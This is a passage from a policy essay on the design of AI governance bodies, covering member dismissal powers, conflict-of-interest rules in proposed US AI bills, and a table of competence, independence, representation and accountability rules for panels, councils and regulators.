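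An AI committee could get much of the benefit of a full public transcript by publishing only its conclusions, its recusals and any dissent a member chose to sign. Employers or governments might punish some members for signing, so an international panel may need to report some disagreements without names.

The power to remove members can be used against those who break the rules, but also to silence those who say something unwelcome. Under WHO's *Regulations for Expert Advisory Panels and Committees*, the Director-General can end an expert's appointment at any time if the organisation's interests require it, but must report this to WHO's Executive Board. The AI Office can dismiss members of the Scientific Panel for breaking the rules on independence without having to make a similar report. The panel's alerts could embarrass the AI Office, so it would be sensible to require the Office to publish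 its reasons for any dismissal. In January 2025, the US Department of Homeland Security ended all memberships of its advisory committees, which it could do without any misconduct by members. A government may reasonably want to choose its own advisers, but a regulator's members need stronger protection because a threat of dismissal could change a ruling.

### The bills before the US Congress

These choices are becoming urgent in the United States. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator for advanced AI in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. The comparison covers testing, licensing and liability, but no rules on who may run the regulator or which interests would disqualify a candidate.

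The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsor has since revised, gave the Commerce Secretary the power to appoint the regulator's head, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill created this post in a single line of its definitions. That line set no qualifications and barred no interests. The Senate normally confirms under secretaries. Skipping confirmation would fill the post faster, but senators would lose the chance to question a candidate in public about shares, past employers and funders.

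The July text focused more on the private organisations that would check the companies. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on their conflicts of interest and funding, and Congress's auditor would report every year on whether they remained independent of the AI industry (*Congress moves at tech pace*). Such rules matter because an organisation that depends on a few large clients may be reluctant to fail one of them. MONITOR also relies on independent organisations to verify companies' work.

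SAFE would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they would have much better evidence than outsiders do. But evaluators who work in one company for years may come to see its problems as its staff do, or hope for a job there. American law already imposes a one-year ban on senior bank examiners working for a bank they recently supervised. Congress could apply the same rule to AI evaluators and have them rotate between companies.

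General ethics law would cover federal officials under all three bills, but it allows waivers of the kind Sacks received. A bill could forbid waivers for shares in AI developers. It should also name someone to decide in place of the regulator's head when the head has to withdraw, because an Under Secretary who acts alone has no other members to take over.

### Matching rules to committees

The table below assigns rules to each kind of body and shows whether each entry rests mainly on evidence or on a value judgement.

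| | Scientific assessment panel | Advisory council | Decision-making body |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Competence** | Research or testing experience in every subject it assesses (evidence) | Experience of building, using and living with AI systems (weak evidence) | Ability to question technical and legal arguments, with specialists on the staff (weak evidence) |
| **Independence** | No current job, contract or large shareholding with an AI developer, and public declarations (evidence) | Public declarations, and no majority for any one sector (value judgement) | The panel's bans, plus waiting periods before and after service (evidence for the bans, value judgement on the length) |
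| **Representation** | A range of disciplines, regions and scientific opinions, but nobody speaks for a group (value judgement) | Seats for groups that would bear the costs, filled by their own organisations (value judgement) | No seats for interest groups, because elected politicians write the law it applies (value judgement) |
| **Accountability** | Published methods, recusals and dissents (weak evidence) | A public reply from the government to each recommendation by a fixed date (weak evidence) | Published reasons, appeals to a court, and removal only for stated causes (value judgement) |

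The best evidence on independence comes from the studies of drug committees, whose findings may not carry over fully to AI. No study can determine how much bias is worth accepting in return for more expertise. The evidence on competence comes mostly from cases and computer simulations. Ireland's and France's experience with citizens' assemblies supports the rule on replies, but two countries are a small sample.

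People who want seats for company leaders would object most to the limit on an advisory council's membership, at least where the council is meant to get companies to build something together. Critics of elite networks would find the independence rules too narrow, since the rules cover money but not a shared outlook. They would also limit how many members can share a funder or former employer. Those who favour independent scientists would accept most of the first column, but would want advisory council members to qualify by what they know rather than whom they represent.

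Advocates for affected groups and poorer countries would ask for seats on the regulator as well, because its rulings decide whose losses the law tolerates. They would also want every unpaid seat to come with a salary or a grant. Supporters of elected governments and lotteries would question whether organisations can speak for the public, and some would fill the council's seats by lottery. They would also be the most uneasy about protecting regulators from dismissal, which makes it harder for a minister to punish an honest ruling but also for voters to remove a regulator they think has failed them.
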